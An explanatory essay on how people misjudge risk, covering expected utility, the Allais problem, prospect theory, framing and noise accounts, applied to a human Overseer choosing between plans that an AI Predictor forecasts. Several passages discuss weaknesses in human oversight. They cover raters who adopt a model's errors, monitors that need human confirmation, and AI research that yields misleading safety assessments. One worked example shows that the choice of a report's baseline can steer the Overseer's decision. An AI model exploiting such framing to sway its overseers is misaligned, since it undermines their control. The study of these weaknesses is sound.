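# How people misjudge risk, and what this means when an overseer must choose between probability distributions

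## What an overseer is asked to do with a probability distribution

Decision theory under risk studies choices between options whose outcomes are uncertain but have known probabilities, such as choices about insurance or medical treatment. AI safety has added another case, in which an AI system (the Predictor) forecasts what each available action would lead to and a human (the Overseer) decides which action to take. For every action, the Predictor reports an outcome distribution, which lists the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Economists call this a lottery when the outcomes are sums of money. The Overseer reads the distributions and either picks one of the actions or rejects them all.

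The arrangement is appealing because it leaves the final say with a person. But since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have recorded people choosing between risky options in ways that depart from the standard theory of rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), that theory still has wide support as an account of how people ought to choose, but researchers no longer generally accept it as a description of how people do choose. Experts disagree about what the departures are, and how much anyone should worry about an Overseer's decisions depends on the answer.

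### Plan A and Plan B

Suppose the Predictor describes two plans. Plan A yields a benefit of 80 for certain. Plan B yields a benefit of 100 with probability 0.99 and a loss of 500 with probability 0.01. The plans could be changes to a power grid, with savings and losses measured in millions of pounds. The loss would come from a blackout.

The simplest way to compare the plans is by expected value, the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Plan A's expected value is 80, and Plan B's is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−500) = 99 − 5 = 94. By this measure B is better by 14, and it stays better unless the chance of the loss is at least 1 in 30, a little over three times the Predictor's estimate.

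A sensible person might still take Plan A. Expected value treats a loss of 500 as five times as bad as a benefit of 100 is good, but the Overseer might disagree if, for example, a loss of 500 would bankrupt the company that runs the grid. Decision theorists allow for this with utility, a number that stands for how good or bad an outcome is to the person choosing. Expected utility is the same sum as before, with utilities in place of the raw outcomes. Suppose the Overseer assigns the benefits utilities of 80 and 100 but the loss a utility of −3,000. Plan B's expected utility is then 99 − 30 = 69, which is less than Plan A's 80. The Overseer should choose A whenever the utility of the loss is below the break-even point of −1,900.

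The certainty equivalent of a risky option is the guaranteed amount that the chooser would find equally good. For someone who judges options only by their expected value, Plan B has a certainty equivalent of 94. For the Overseer who dreads bankruptcy, it is 69, so she would give up 25 in expected value to avoid the risk. The measure is useful because it reduces a whole distribution to one number that she can compare with the 80 from Plan A.

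An Overseer can compare some plans without judging how bad the loss is. Suppose Plan C has the same outcomes as Plan B, but with a 0.02 probability of the loss and a 0.98 probability of the benefit. Plan B gives at least as high a chance as Plan C of reaching any given level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching 100, so B has first-order stochastic dominance over C. Anyone who prefers better outcomes to worse ones should choose B over C, whether she puts the loss at −500 or −3,000. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A gives a better chance of getting at least 80 and only B gives any chance of getting 100. Choosing C over B is a mistake on almost any theory, but it is much harder to say what would count as a mistake when choosing between A and B.

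### Why multiply and add?

A rational person might care most about the worst case or the most likely result, so the claim that she must weigh outcomes by their probabilities and sum them needs an argument. The best-known argument for this rule, called expected utility, comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1947 derived it from four axioms, or conditions on preferences.

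Completeness requires that the Overseer can compare any two plans, either ranking one above the other or judging them equally good. Transitivity requires that if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C. Continuity requires that if she ranks A above B and B above C, some probabilistic mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, so no outcome can be so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering.

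The most important axiom is independence, which requires that a preference between two options not change when both are mixed, in equal proportion, with the same third option. Suppose the grid project goes ahead only if a coin lands heads, and the outcome is 0 if it lands tails. Plan A becomes an even chance of 80 or nothing. Plan B becomes a 49.5% chance of 100, a 0.5% chance of losing 500 and a 50% chance of nothing. Under the axiom, an Overseer who preferred A without the coin toss must also prefer it with the toss. The reasoning is that her choice makes no difference on tails, and on heads she faces the original decision.

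We can build the utilities from these conditions by assigning 0 to the worst outcome in the example, −500, and 1 to the best, 100. By continuity, there is some probability p at which the Overseer would be indifferent between 80 for certain and a gamble that pays 100 with probability p and −500 otherwise. The utility of 80 is then p. Independence allows her to replace the 80 in any plan with that gamble. Every plan is then equivalent to a single gamble between 100 and −500, and she should prefer the plan with the highest chance of 100. That chance equals the plan's expected utility, which is the sum of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

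In this form, Plan B offers a 0.99 chance of the best outcome and Plan A is worth a chance of p, so the choice depends only on whether p is above 0.99. If the Overseer takes the figures at face value, p is 580/600, or about 0.967, and she should choose B. If she values the loss at −3,000, p is 3,080/3,100, or about 0.994, and she should choose A.

Nobody seriously disputes the mathematics. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs line by line, and verified that the utilities exist and are unique (up to the choice of a zero and a unit). Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a version that Herstein and Milnor proved in 1953, which needs only a much weaker form of independence: if two options are equally good, they remain equally good when each is mixed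 fifty-fifty with a third. So a critic who thinks that a rational person may depart from expected utility has to reject one of the axioms. Most rival theories drop or relax independence.

The theorem requires only that the Overseer's choices fit some set of utilities. She can decide for herself how bad a blackout is, she can be cautious, and she doesn't have to do sums in her head. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach in 1954 to cases where nobody states the probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he showed that if a person's preferences obey a somewhat longer list of axioms, those preferences determine both her utilities and her degrees of belief. This matters for oversight because the Overseer may doubt the Predictor's 0.01. If she has seen the Predictor underrate disasters, she can reasonably act as though the chance were 0.04.

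### What "irrational" can mean

Suppose the Overseer picks Plan A, and a colleague who has calculated the expected values calls the choice irrational. The colleague could mean any of three things.

She may have misread the distribution. If she saw "0.01" but took it to mean something like 4 in 100, she would have valued Plan B at 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 500 = 76, which made A look better by 4. Her values and reasoning are fine, but she has a false belief about what the Predictor reported, unlike the Overseer who read the figure correctly and distrusts it.

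The overseer may have read every number correctly but combined them inconsistently. The sign would be a pair of choices that no single set of utilities can produce, such as choosing Plan A over Plan B in the original problem, but the diluted B over the diluted A once the coin toss is added. A cruder case would be choosing Plan C over Plan B because the table's layout confused her.

Or she may hold an unusual but consistent attitude to risk. She puts the loss at −3,000 in every decision where it comes up, and would give the same answer tomorrow. Her colleague may find her too cautious, but he can't point to an error.

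No one can tell from a single choice of Plan A which of these has happened, and the remedies conflict. If the Overseer misread the probabilities, she needs a better display. If she combined the probabilities and outcomes inconsistently, that is a reason to let a machine do the arithmetic once she has stated how much she cares about each outcome. If her choice reflects a consistent attitude, nothing needs fixing, and an institution that "corrected" it would be replacing her values with those of whoever designed the correction. To find out which happened, a researcher has to observe several related choices and ask the Overseer what she thought the probabilities were.

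Even then, the borders are contested. A violation of independence is an inconsistency if reason requires the axiom, but some philosophers deny that it does. Researchers therefore interpret the same choices differently. Some think people distort risk in stable, predictable ways. Others think most departures from the standard theory come from the difficulty of the problem, so the same person would choose differently if the options were simpler. Some of these departures may also be reasonable attitudes to risk that the theory is too narrow to allow.

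### Where overseers meet such choices

In the purest case, a conditional prediction scheme, an AI system only forecasts what would follow from each action, and people choose. Most human oversight today does not separate the two so clearly. Developers train AI models partly on the judgements of human raters, who compare outputs and state which they prefer. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes raters who judge text, code or actions whose quality is knowable in principle but may not be apparent yet, and who know less about the task than the model does. A rater may not be able to tell from reading a program whether it will run. When she prefers an ambitious program to a plain one, she is choosing something like Plan B over Plan A, but without being given the probabilities. The agenda also covers systems in which automated filters watch an AI agent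 for suspicious behaviour, and it predicts that any costly response to an alarm will eventually need a human to confirm it. That person must also act before she knows whether the alarm is genuine.

Decisions to release an AI system have the same structure with higher stakes. Holding the system back is the safe plan, and releasing it brings a larger benefit along with some chance of serious harm. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research used to estimate that chance. They argue that the agents could produce a convincing but badly misleading safety assessment without any intention to deceive, because the research involves many tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. Sound individual results can also mislead when someone combines them wrongly.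 Ten reassuring tests that all depend on one flawed measurement provide little more evidence than one test, and anyone who treats them as independent will put the chance of harm too low. Such errors arise before the Overseer compares any options, so she may consistently weigh a 0.01 chance of harm against the benefits when the estimate should have been 0.04.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 preprint by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, states the worry most broadly. They point out that human judgements enter at every stage of making an AI system behave as people want, from selecting training data to supervising finished systems at work, and that researchers have studied those judgements surprisingly little. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision. One is biased and context-sensitive judgement, which would include most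 of the oddities of risky choice. The others are that people's values differ and conflict, that people have limited attention and can only get through so much material, that they are limited in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and that they struggle to verify work beyond their own expertise.

All five can affect a single choice between Plan A and Plan B. Even if bias were completely cured, two Overseers could still disagree about how bad a blackout is. One of them might be looking at her fortieth pair of plans that day, and she might be unable to tell whether the grid would have failed anyway or to check where the 0.01 came from.

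It is less certain how much the bias itself matters in practice. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop paper from an overlapping group (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), lists several effects known from laboratory work. An irrelevant extra option can shift a preference between two others, so adding Plan C could change whether the Overseer prefers A or B. Seeing a number beforehand can move a person's estimate towards it. People also tend to stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. The paper asserts that these effects distort the feedback used to train commercial AI systems, but acknowledges that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text. The assertion therefore relies heavily on results from other settings.

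More direct evidence on verification comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI model was being deceptive and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three unaided raters answered correctly 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for an AI model, Anthropic's Sonnet. The human judgements were still useful because the committees and Sonnet often failed on different questions. A referee who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

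When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, the committees' accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet had answered correctly by itself, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it had got wrong. Shi and colleagues ran the aided and unaided conditions as separate studies and could not establish that raters had been assigned at random, so differences between the groups may account for part of the fall. The questions also had right answers, whereas the choice between Plan A and Plan B has none until somebody decides how bad the loss would be. The study is therefore evidence about whether an Overseer can catch a faulty forecast, but provides little evidence about her attitude to risk. If people rely on a Predictor as these raters seem to have relied on Sonnet, they will often adopt its mistakes about the probabilities.

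## The view that people distort risk in predictable ways

An Overseer could accept every number in the Predictor's report and still choose badly. On one influential view, her mistakes would be predictable, because people treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are and judge outcomes by comparison with whatever they take as normal. A designer who knew this pattern could perhaps correct for it. The evidence begins with a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais put to an audience of economists in Paris in 1952.

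### The Allais problem

In a common modern version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. The second choice is between a 0.11 chance of $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

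No set of utilities can produce both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers the certain million must have

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

If she also prefers the chance of $5 million in the second choice, then

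0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1),

which contradicts the earlier result. The proof assumes nothing about how much she values money, so she can't escape it by being cautious or poor. Within each choice, the two options share an 0.89 chance of the same outcome ($1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second), and the independence axiom requires her to ignore what they share. Allais himself thought the pattern reasonable.

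In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller sums. Of their respondents, 82% preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then removed the 66% chance of 2,400 from both options. Now 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Most people rejected a one-point drop in their chance of winning when it meant giving up a certain prize, but accepted the same drop when they would probably win nothing either way.

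Kahneman and Tversky called this extra appeal of guaranteed outcomes the certainty effect. It also appears in how people's choices change when both probabilities shrink by the same factor. In one experiment, 80% of people chose 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires u(3,000) to be greater than 0.8 u(4,000), and the second requires it to be less.

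This is the coin toss from the grid example with different odds. An Overseer who chose like these people might prefer the guaranteed plan when the project was sure to go ahead and the gamble when the project would probably fall through. Plan A is certain, so the effect should make it more attractive than its benefit of 80 justifies.

The pattern appears even when people aren't given probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers an Allais problem with payoffs that depended on how far the Dow Jones index moved by the next day. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more than 35. Most managers (68%) chose the certain $25,000. When the payoff for a rise of less than 30 points was changed to nothing for both options,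 77% chose the one that might pay $75,000. Because 53% of the managers individually made this inconsistent pair of choices, the result isn't an artefact of combining different people's answers.

### Gains, losses and descriptions

People are drawn to sure gains and averse to sure losses. Tversky and Kahneman measured both tendencies in 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. Over three one-hour sessions, the students chose repeatedly between a gamble and a range of sure amounts, and the researchers used these choices to work out each gamble's certainty equivalent. The table gives the median certainty equivalents for some gambles with a prize or loss of $100, with the expected value in brackets.

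| Gamble | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | $14 ($5) | $78 ($95) |
| Losing $100 | −$8 (−$5) | −$84 (−$95) |

The students overvalued a small chance of winning, like buyers of lottery tickets, and would pay $8 to avoid a small chance of losing $100, like buyers of insurance. They were cautious about a likely gain but preferred to gamble when facing a likely loss. This combination is called the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts, although not in every answer.

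Caution in one kind of gamble barely predicted caution in some other kinds, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people have no general trait of risk aversion. An institution that appointed an Overseer because she was cautious about likely gains therefore couldn't expect her to be cautious about likely losses. When students valued the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55, so an institution would also learn little about any one person from a few test questions.

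Whether people see an outcome as a gain or a loss depends on their reference point, which a change of wording can shift. In their best-known demonstration, from 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a second programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die.

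Psychologists call this a framing effect. It is harder to defend than the Allais pattern because the two groups faced the same outcomes with the same probabilities, described differently. If an Overseer reverses her choice when the Predictor only rewords its report, she can't justify the reversal by her attitude to blackouts.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky combined these findings in 1979 in a model called prospect theory. Their 1992 revision, cumulative prospect theory, gives every option a score and predicts that a person will choose the option with the highest score. Like expected utility, it multiplies a value for each outcome by a weight, but it calculates both the values and the weights differently.

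The values depend on distance from the reference point. For a gain of x, the value is

v(x) = x^0.88,

and for a loss of x it is

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88.

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional unit matters less than the one before. Increasing a loss from 0 to 20 feels worse than increasing it from 480 to 500. The multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion, so a loss of 100 hurts 2.25 times as much as a gain of 100 pleases.

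The weights replace the probabilities. For gains, the weighting function is

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

For losses, w⁻ has the same form with 0.69 in place of 0.61. All four numbers (0.88, 2.25, 0.61 and 0.69) are medians of estimates for the 25 students. The curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between, so moving from impossible to slightly possible, or from nearly certain to certain, changes the weight more than an equal change in the middle. Under these estimates, a person gives a 0.10 chance of a gain a weight of 0.19 and a 0.90 chance a weight of 0.71.

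Applying the function to each probability separately can make a worse option score higher when there are many outcomes. For example, a plan might have ten equally likely benefits, from 80 to 89. Each has a probability of 0.10 and would receive a weight of 0.19, so the weights would add up to almost 1.9. The plan would score higher than a guaranteed 100, even though every benefit is below 100. In the 1979 model, Kahneman and Tversky avoided such violations of first-order stochastic dominance by assuming that people discard obviously dominated options before they evaluate the rest.

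The 1992 version removes the problem with rank-dependent weights, an idea the economist John Quiggin had proposed for decisions under risk. The weight on a gain is w⁺ of the probability of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the probability of doing strictly better. If the gains are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the weight on xᵢ is

πᵢ = w⁺(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w⁺(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ).

Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst outcome. The weight πᵢ on a loss is w⁻ of the probability of doing at least that badly, minus w⁻ of the probability of doing strictly worse. An option's score is the sum of πᵢ × v(xᵢ) over all its outcomes. An outcome of 0 is neither a gain nor a loss.

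In the example with ten benefits, the best outcome now gets a weight of w⁺(0.10) − w⁺(0) = 0.19. The next best gets w⁺(0.20) − w⁺(0.10), or about 0.07, and the worst gets 1 − w⁺(0.90), or about 0.29. The weights sum to 1, and the plan can no longer beat a guaranteed 100. People who fit the model give the best and worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant, and give those in between less.

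### Scoring Plan A and Plan B

Suppose the Overseer compares both plans with doing nothing, so that her reference point is 0. Plan A is a certain gain of 80, and its score is

80^0.88 = 47.3.

Plan B has one gain and one loss. The values are 100^0.88 = 57.5 for the benefit and −2.25 × 500^0.88 = −533.7 for the blackout. The weights are w⁺(0.99) = 0.912 and w⁻(0.01) = 0.0397. Plan B therefore scores

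0.912 × 57.5 − 0.0397 × 533.7 = 52.5 − 21.2 = 31.3,

and the Overseer chooses Plan A. The weights add up to only about 0.95 because the theory calculates them separately for gains and losses.

Now suppose that the grid already had a target of 100, and the Predictor reports each plan as a departure from the target. Plan A becomes a certain shortfall of 20. Plan B meets the target with probability 0.99 and falls short by 600 with probability 0.01. Every outcome is the same as before, but the reference point is 100. Plan A scores

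−2.25 × 20^0.88 = −31.4.

Meeting the target has a value of 0, so only the shortfall counts towards Plan B's score:

0.0397 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) = 0.0397 × (−626.5) = −24.9.

Plan B now ranks first. If the theory describes the Overseer, whoever chooses the baseline for the Predictor's report can determine which plan she approves, without misstating any probability.

Her certainty equivalent for Plan B changes with the reference point. With the reference point at 0, she values Plan B the same as a guaranteed benefit of 50. With it at 100, she values Plan B the same as a guaranteed shortfall of about 15, which is a benefit of about 85. Plan B's expected value is 94 in both cases, so she undervalues it both times. Her choice under the target still agrees with the expected values because she dislikes the other plan's certain shortfall more.

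The reversal depends more on probability weighting than on loss aversion, the most famous part of the theory. At a reference point of 0, Plan B would score 51.6 and win if the true probabilities replaced the weights. Loss aversion doesn't produce the reversal. With the reference point still at 0, lowering the loss-aversion multiplier from 2.25 to 1 would leave Plan B at 43.0, below Plan A's 47.3. With the reference point at 100, both plans contain only shortfalls, so the multiplier scales both scores equally and can't change their order.

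The result therefore depends on how people treat a probability of 0.01, which the 1992 experiment measured poorly. Tversky and Kahneman claim that their formula fits well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them. With the other estimates held fixed, the Overseer's choice changes with the description only if she gives the blackout a weight between about 0.01 and 0.05. If the weight is lower, she takes Plan B under both descriptions, and if it is higher, she takes Plan A under both.

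The students' answers fall on both sides of the upper limit. Their median answer equated a 1% chance of losing $200 with a sure loss of $3, which implies a weight of about 0.025. For a 1% chance of losing $400, the median answer was $14, which implies a weight of about 0.052. So the theory gives firmer support to the general claim that changing the baseline can reverse a choice than to this particular prediction about the grid.

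### How well the findings hold up

The basic findings behind prospect theory have survived replication, unlike several other well-known findings in psychology. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 questions from the original 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results matched the original on 94% of the questions, and 12 of the 13 contrasts between pairs of questions also held, but most of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest effect, the tendency for preferences to flip when gains become losses, appeared in 73% of the tests across countries.

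Prospect theory could account for 91% of the participants' pairs of choices, compared with about 44% for expected utility. This comparison favors prospect theory because it permits every pair that expected utility permits, and many others. A fairer measure of its contribution is the 47% of pairs that it alone could explain. The most common number of such pairs per person was five out of 13, so the average pattern doesn't reliably predict how an individual Overseer will answer a particular question.

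Most of these questions were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with real money. Tversky and Kahneman also paid their students a flat $25, whatever they chose. In defense, they cited experiments by the economist Colin Camerer in which several hundred people gave essentially the same answers whether or not they would actually play the gambles. They acknowledged that payment changed answers in some studies, but not enough to remove any of the major violations of expected utility.

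Loss aversion is less secure. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles. The average was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. An earlier version (2021) put the median at 1.69 and found that almost 94% of the estimates were above 1, meaning that losses weighed more than gains. It also described a narrower analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, who reanalysed the raw data behind 19 estimates and got an average of 1.31. So the familiar 2.25 from 25 students is probably too high.

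Even a better estimate of average loss aversion might mislead, because people differ. In paid surveys of 3,000 people representative of the US population, about half were willing to accept gambles that would lose money on average. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may help explain why studies of students find so much of it.

Measured loss aversion also depends on which other gambles people see. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart showed in 2015 that they could make loss aversion disappear, or reverse, by changing the range of gains and losses in a set of fifty-fifty bets. *Acceptance of mixed gambles*, a reply to critics of that experiment, argues that such estimates are not a reliable measure of loss aversion. A loss of 20 may seem larger to someone who has just seen losses of 5 and 10 than to someone who has just seen losses of 40. An Overseer's apparent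 aversion to blackouts might depend on which other plans she has recently reviewed.

The dispute over the multiplier hardly matters for Plan A and Plan B, because their order stays the same for any value from 1 to 2.25. The evidence on probability weighting matters more, and it supports the theory better. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers. On average, people were less sensitive to changes in probability the further those changes were from impossibility or certainty, as Tversky and Kahneman had proposed. But the estimates varied systematically with how researchers elicited them, so an institution that measured its Overseer's weighting by asking for certainty equivalents couldn't safely use the result to correct her choices between pairs of plans.

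### Are the formulas right?

People could violate expected utility regularly without following the formulas of cumulative prospect theory. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger tested rank dependence directly in 2020. They showed people gambles with three possible prizes, raised one prize slightly, and measured how far they could lower a second before the change stopped being attractive. This gives the relative weight of the two prizes. They then moved the third prize from above the raised prize to below it, which changed the ranking without changing any probability.

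Cumulative prospect theory predicts that the relative weights will jump when the ranking of the outcomes changes. Bernheim and Sprenger found no sign of even a modest jump, although the same people clearly didn't take probabilities at face value. People also didn't violate dominance in the way implied by the older version of prospect theory, which ignores ranking. Bernheim and Sprenger suggested that people may instead dislike options with many outcomes, which is close to the view that complexity causes these distortions.

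Plan B has only one gain and one loss, so its score doesn't depend on how gains are ranked against each other, or losses against each other. A realistic Predictor might report ten sizes of blackout, each with its own probability, and the ranking would then affect the score. Someone who tried to correct the Overseer's choices with the 1992 weights could add new errors.

A more basic objection is that some apparent distortions may be random mistakes. Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, explain how random error can produce the same pattern as the certainty effect. Suppose a person who values money at face value chooses between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a sure 3,000. The gamble is worth 3,200 to her, so it is better by 200. If the experimenter divides both probabilities by four, the gap shrinks to 50. The same amount of random error will reverse the smaller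 gap more often, so her choices will move closer to fifty-fifty even though her utilities haven't changed.

Such noise can reverse the majority choice in a group, though it can't do so for a single person whose errors are equally likely to favour either option. If most people slightly prefer the certain sum while the rest strongly prefer the gamble, noise will split the choices of those with slight preferences almost evenly but barely change the others, so the majority may switch to the gamble. In 2024 McGranaghan and colleagues tried to remove this confusion by having 900 people value the options instead of choosing between them. They found no systematic preference of the kind the certainty effect implies, although the usual pattern returned when the same people made choices.

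Lim and Strzalecki propose a way to test for real violations using choices alone. The experimenter would use two pairs of options for which expected utility theory implies the same difference in utility. If errors are equally large in both pairs, the same share of people should choose the safer option in each. In the certainty-effect example, they would keep the second choice but change the first to 3,000 for certain against a gamble with a 20% chance of 4,000, a 75% chance of 3,000 and a 5% chance of nothing. The difference in utility is then 0.05 in both pairs.

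The Allais problem already has this property. In both of its choices, the difference in expected utility between the options is 0.11 u(1) − 0.10 u(5) − 0.01 u(0), so with equal noise, the same share of people would pick the safer option each time. In the 1979 version, that share fell from 82% to 17%, and among the money managers it fell from 68% to 23%. Equal noise can't explain these drops. Defenders of expected utility would have to argue that people make different errors when one option is certain, perhaps because a certain option is easier to evaluate.

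Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed experiments on the Allais effect in 2022 and concluded that it was fragile. It was most likely to appear with large hypothetical prizes, and some probabilities reversed it. This counts against treating it as a fixed bias of known size. But it can also appear when the stakes are real. When Tversky and Kahneman offered 98 Stanford students prizes of $10 and $30 that depended on a football match, and paid one student in ten, 46% made the inconsistent pair of choices.

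In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues compared theories by training neural networks to predict people's choices on about 13,000 problems, far more than any earlier study had used. Some networks had to follow the structure of an existing theory but learned the shape of its curves from the data. Those based on prospect theory predicted choices better than those based on expected utility. The most accurate models also let the valuation of one gamble depend on the other, which standard prospect theory doesn't allow.

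A model can predict choices better than expected utility does even when none of those choices violates expected utility. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws prizes at random from a continuous range, some set of utilities will almost surely fit the answers, whatever people choose, because the prizes don't repeat and each can be assigned its own utility. They checked the dataset and found no participant whose choices violated expected utility in its general form. When they added the requirement that more money be better, 2,035 participants had questions that could reveal a violation, and 414 of them committed one.

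A 2024 reanalysis by Thomas and colleagues suggests that noise also affected what the networks learned. When one gamble was plainly better than another, Peterson's online participants chose the better one less reliably than participants in an earlier laboratory study. If someone clicks at random between Plan B and Plan C, a flexible model will fit those choices as if they reflected unusual preferences.

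### Trained overseers

An institution would presumably give the Overseer's job to a trained person, but training may not remove the distortions. The money managers worked with financial risk every day, and most of them still violated independence. In another study that Tversky and Kahneman cite, experienced oil executives showed the fourfold pattern with substantial, though hypothetical, gains and losses. However, John List and Michael Haigh found in 2005 that professional traders made inconsistent choices in Allais problems less often than students did, so practice with markets may help with some problems of this kind.

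Framing affects professionals too. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked physicians, patients and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave better long-term survival, but some patients died during it. The share of respondents who chose radiation was 18% when the figures showed how many patients survived and 44% when they showed how many died. The effect was no smaller among the physicians, who knew that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths.

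Experiments with people in government found much the same. Sheffer and colleagues tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel in 2018, with problems like the disease question. The wording strongly affected how willing they were to take risks, and across all the tests they were at least as prone to error as ordinary citizens. In 2019 Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found framing effects among staff at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, whose jobs required them to weigh evidence impartially.

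Teaching Overseers about the problem may not help much. In the 19-country replication, participants who had heard of loss aversion answered almost exactly like everyone else, differing slightly on two of the 13 contrasts. Discussion may help more. Banuri and colleagues also had policy staff talk through decisions together, and their results suggest that this can reduce some of the biases. When a group argues about Plan A and Plan B, one member may describe the plans as departures from the target while another describes them as gains over doing nothing.

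## The view that the distortions are errors caused by complexity

To value Plan A, the Overseer only has to look at the number 80. To value Plan B, she must judge how bad a blackout would be, scale that judgement down to a 0.01 chance, do the same for the benefit and combine the results. Some economists and psychologists think this extra work explains much of what prospect theory describes. In their view, most people find it hard to tell what a risky option is worth, so they approximate, and their approximations go wrong in regular ways. Most people, on this account, have no special taste for long shots or dread of small risks.

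If this is right, an Overseer who rejects Plan B may not be expressing her values, and helping her see what the plan is worth wouldn't override them.

### Why an unsure judge moves towards the middle

Someone who glimpses a stranger through fog and guesses that he is 2.1 metres tall should revise the guess downwards, because few people are that tall and the fog may have misled her. The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose a person is used to probabilities that average 0.5, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.3. When she considers a stated probability, her impression of it is a little blurred, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both spreads follow a bell curve, her best estimate is

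estimate = w × impression + (1 − w) × 0.5, where w = 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.9.

An impression of 0.10 becomes an estimate of 0.14, and 0.90 becomes 0.86. She therefore values a 10% chance of $25 at $3.50 instead of $2.50, and a 90% chance at $21.50 instead of $22.50. With losses, she would pay $3.50 to escape a 10% chance of losing $25, but only $21.50 to escape a 90% chance. Her choices show the fourfold pattern even though she cares only about expected value.

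The imprecision is in a person's sense of how much a 10% chance should count, or in how she combines that chance with the prize, rather than in reading the "10%", which hardly anyone gets wrong.

Even a smaller distortion than this would lead the Overseer to reject Plan B. If she moved the 0.01 only a twentieth of the way towards 0.5, she would treat it as 0.0345. Plan B would then be worth 96.55 − 17.25 = 79.3, just below Plan A's 80. But this result depends on the scale. Some models of perception use the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability, and on that scale the same fractional move changes a probability near 0 much less. She would then have to move the 0.01 more than a quarter of the way towards even odds before she preferred Plan A.

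The formula also implies that people who are less sure should distort more. If the blur grows from 0.1 to 0.3, w falls to 0.5 and an impression of 0.10 becomes 0.30. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber studied this link in 2023 by asking people how likely it was that their own decisions were not the best ones, a doubt they called cognitive uncertainty. They also made some problems harder. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, by the economist Ryan Oprea (2024), summarises their work as showing that people who doubt their calculations fall back on a default answer, so they respond too little to the numbers they are given. Enke and Graeber found that this accounted for much of probability weighting, and also for errors in forecasting and in revising beliefs after new evidence.

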